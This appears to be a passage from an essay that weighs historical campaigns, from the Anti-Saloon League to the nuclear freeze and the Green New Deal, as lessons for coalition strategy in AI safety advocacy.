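| Anti-Saloon League | Alcohol alone | Almost anyone | Became law in full, then repealed |
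| Nuclear freeze | One demand, sometimes with social spending | Broad | Became a non-binding resolution |
| Green New Deal | Climate with many reforms | Mostly on the left | Parts passed in 2022, then were cut back |
| Online Safety Act | Led by harm to children | Children's charities and others | Passed, without some duties concerning adults |

An issue added to a campaign should need the same remedy as the original issue, or remove an obstacle to that remedy. The League's allies had very different motives, but an income tax made prohibition affordable, and the League expected women's votes to help pass the ban. A job guarantee doesn't reduce emissions, so a legislator can support it without supporting the climate policy. For AI, a call for independent inspections before release meets this condition. Payments to workers who lose their jobs meet it only if they make a halt easier to accept.

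It also matters whether people associate the issue with one party. The League supported candidates of either party, and in 1917 large majorities of both parties voted for its amendment. In Marshall and colleagues' experiment, social justice measures reduced conservative support for the climate policies even though nobody mentioned a party, because people could recognise the politics from the content. Children's safety is less partisan than a basic income. But these associations change, and data centres may be becoming a partisan issue now that Democrats have won elections by opposing them.

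Finally, a campaign has to keep its main demand through the bargaining. The League attacked a governor who altered its bill, which taught other politicians not to try. The freeze campaign had no such power over Congress. If an AI coalition agrees on a clause it won't trade away, its members must be willing to oppose their own bill if legislators remove that clause. Members can easily promise this beforehand, but will find it painful to do once most of them have nearly got what they wanted.

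### Where AI is a different problem

People who look to history for advice tend to pick movements that succeeded. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, by a member of Social Change Lab, names five ingredients of a successful movement, including anger, a triggering event and a strong leader. Its examples include the civil rights movement and Greta Thunberg's school strikes, and it urges campaigners to link screenwriters' strikes and wrongful arrests to warnings about extinction. But many forgotten movements must also have had grievances and strong leaders. Finding out what linking harms achieves would require also studying the movements that linked them and disappeared. The cases in this section have a similar weakness, because historians usually argue about a campaign's strategy only after it has become famous.

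Success is also hard to define. The textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* notes that groups within one movement may disagree about its goals. Wittner can call the freeze campaign a success because missiles disappeared, while someone who wanted an actual freeze can call it a failure because factories kept making warheads.

The League took about 26 years, from 1893 to 1919, to get its amendment, and alcohol changed little in that time. AI campaigners may not have that long, and their audience's view of the problem will keep shifting as the technology changes. Those changes could help them. Meyer argues that protest against nuclear weapons comes in bursts, in response to changes in politics, technology and strategy. If AI campaigns follow the same pattern, much of their success will depend on having a demand ready when something alarming happens.

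Campaigns in other causes warned of harms that voters had some experience of, whereas nobody has experienced extinction from AI. The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest of these precedents because it also asked rival powers to stop an arms race together. But each side in the Cold War could count many of the other's missiles by satellite, and it may be much harder to check that nobody is training a dangerous model.

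Prohibition lasted less than 14 years, and historians generally call it a failure. Many people who fear extinction would be delighted with a 14-year halt to the most advanced AI, because researchers could use the time to learn how to control it. The comparison is weakest on lawbreaking, because Prohibition could reduce drinking even with thousands of illegal stills, while a ban on superintelligence could fail completely if one developer ignored it.
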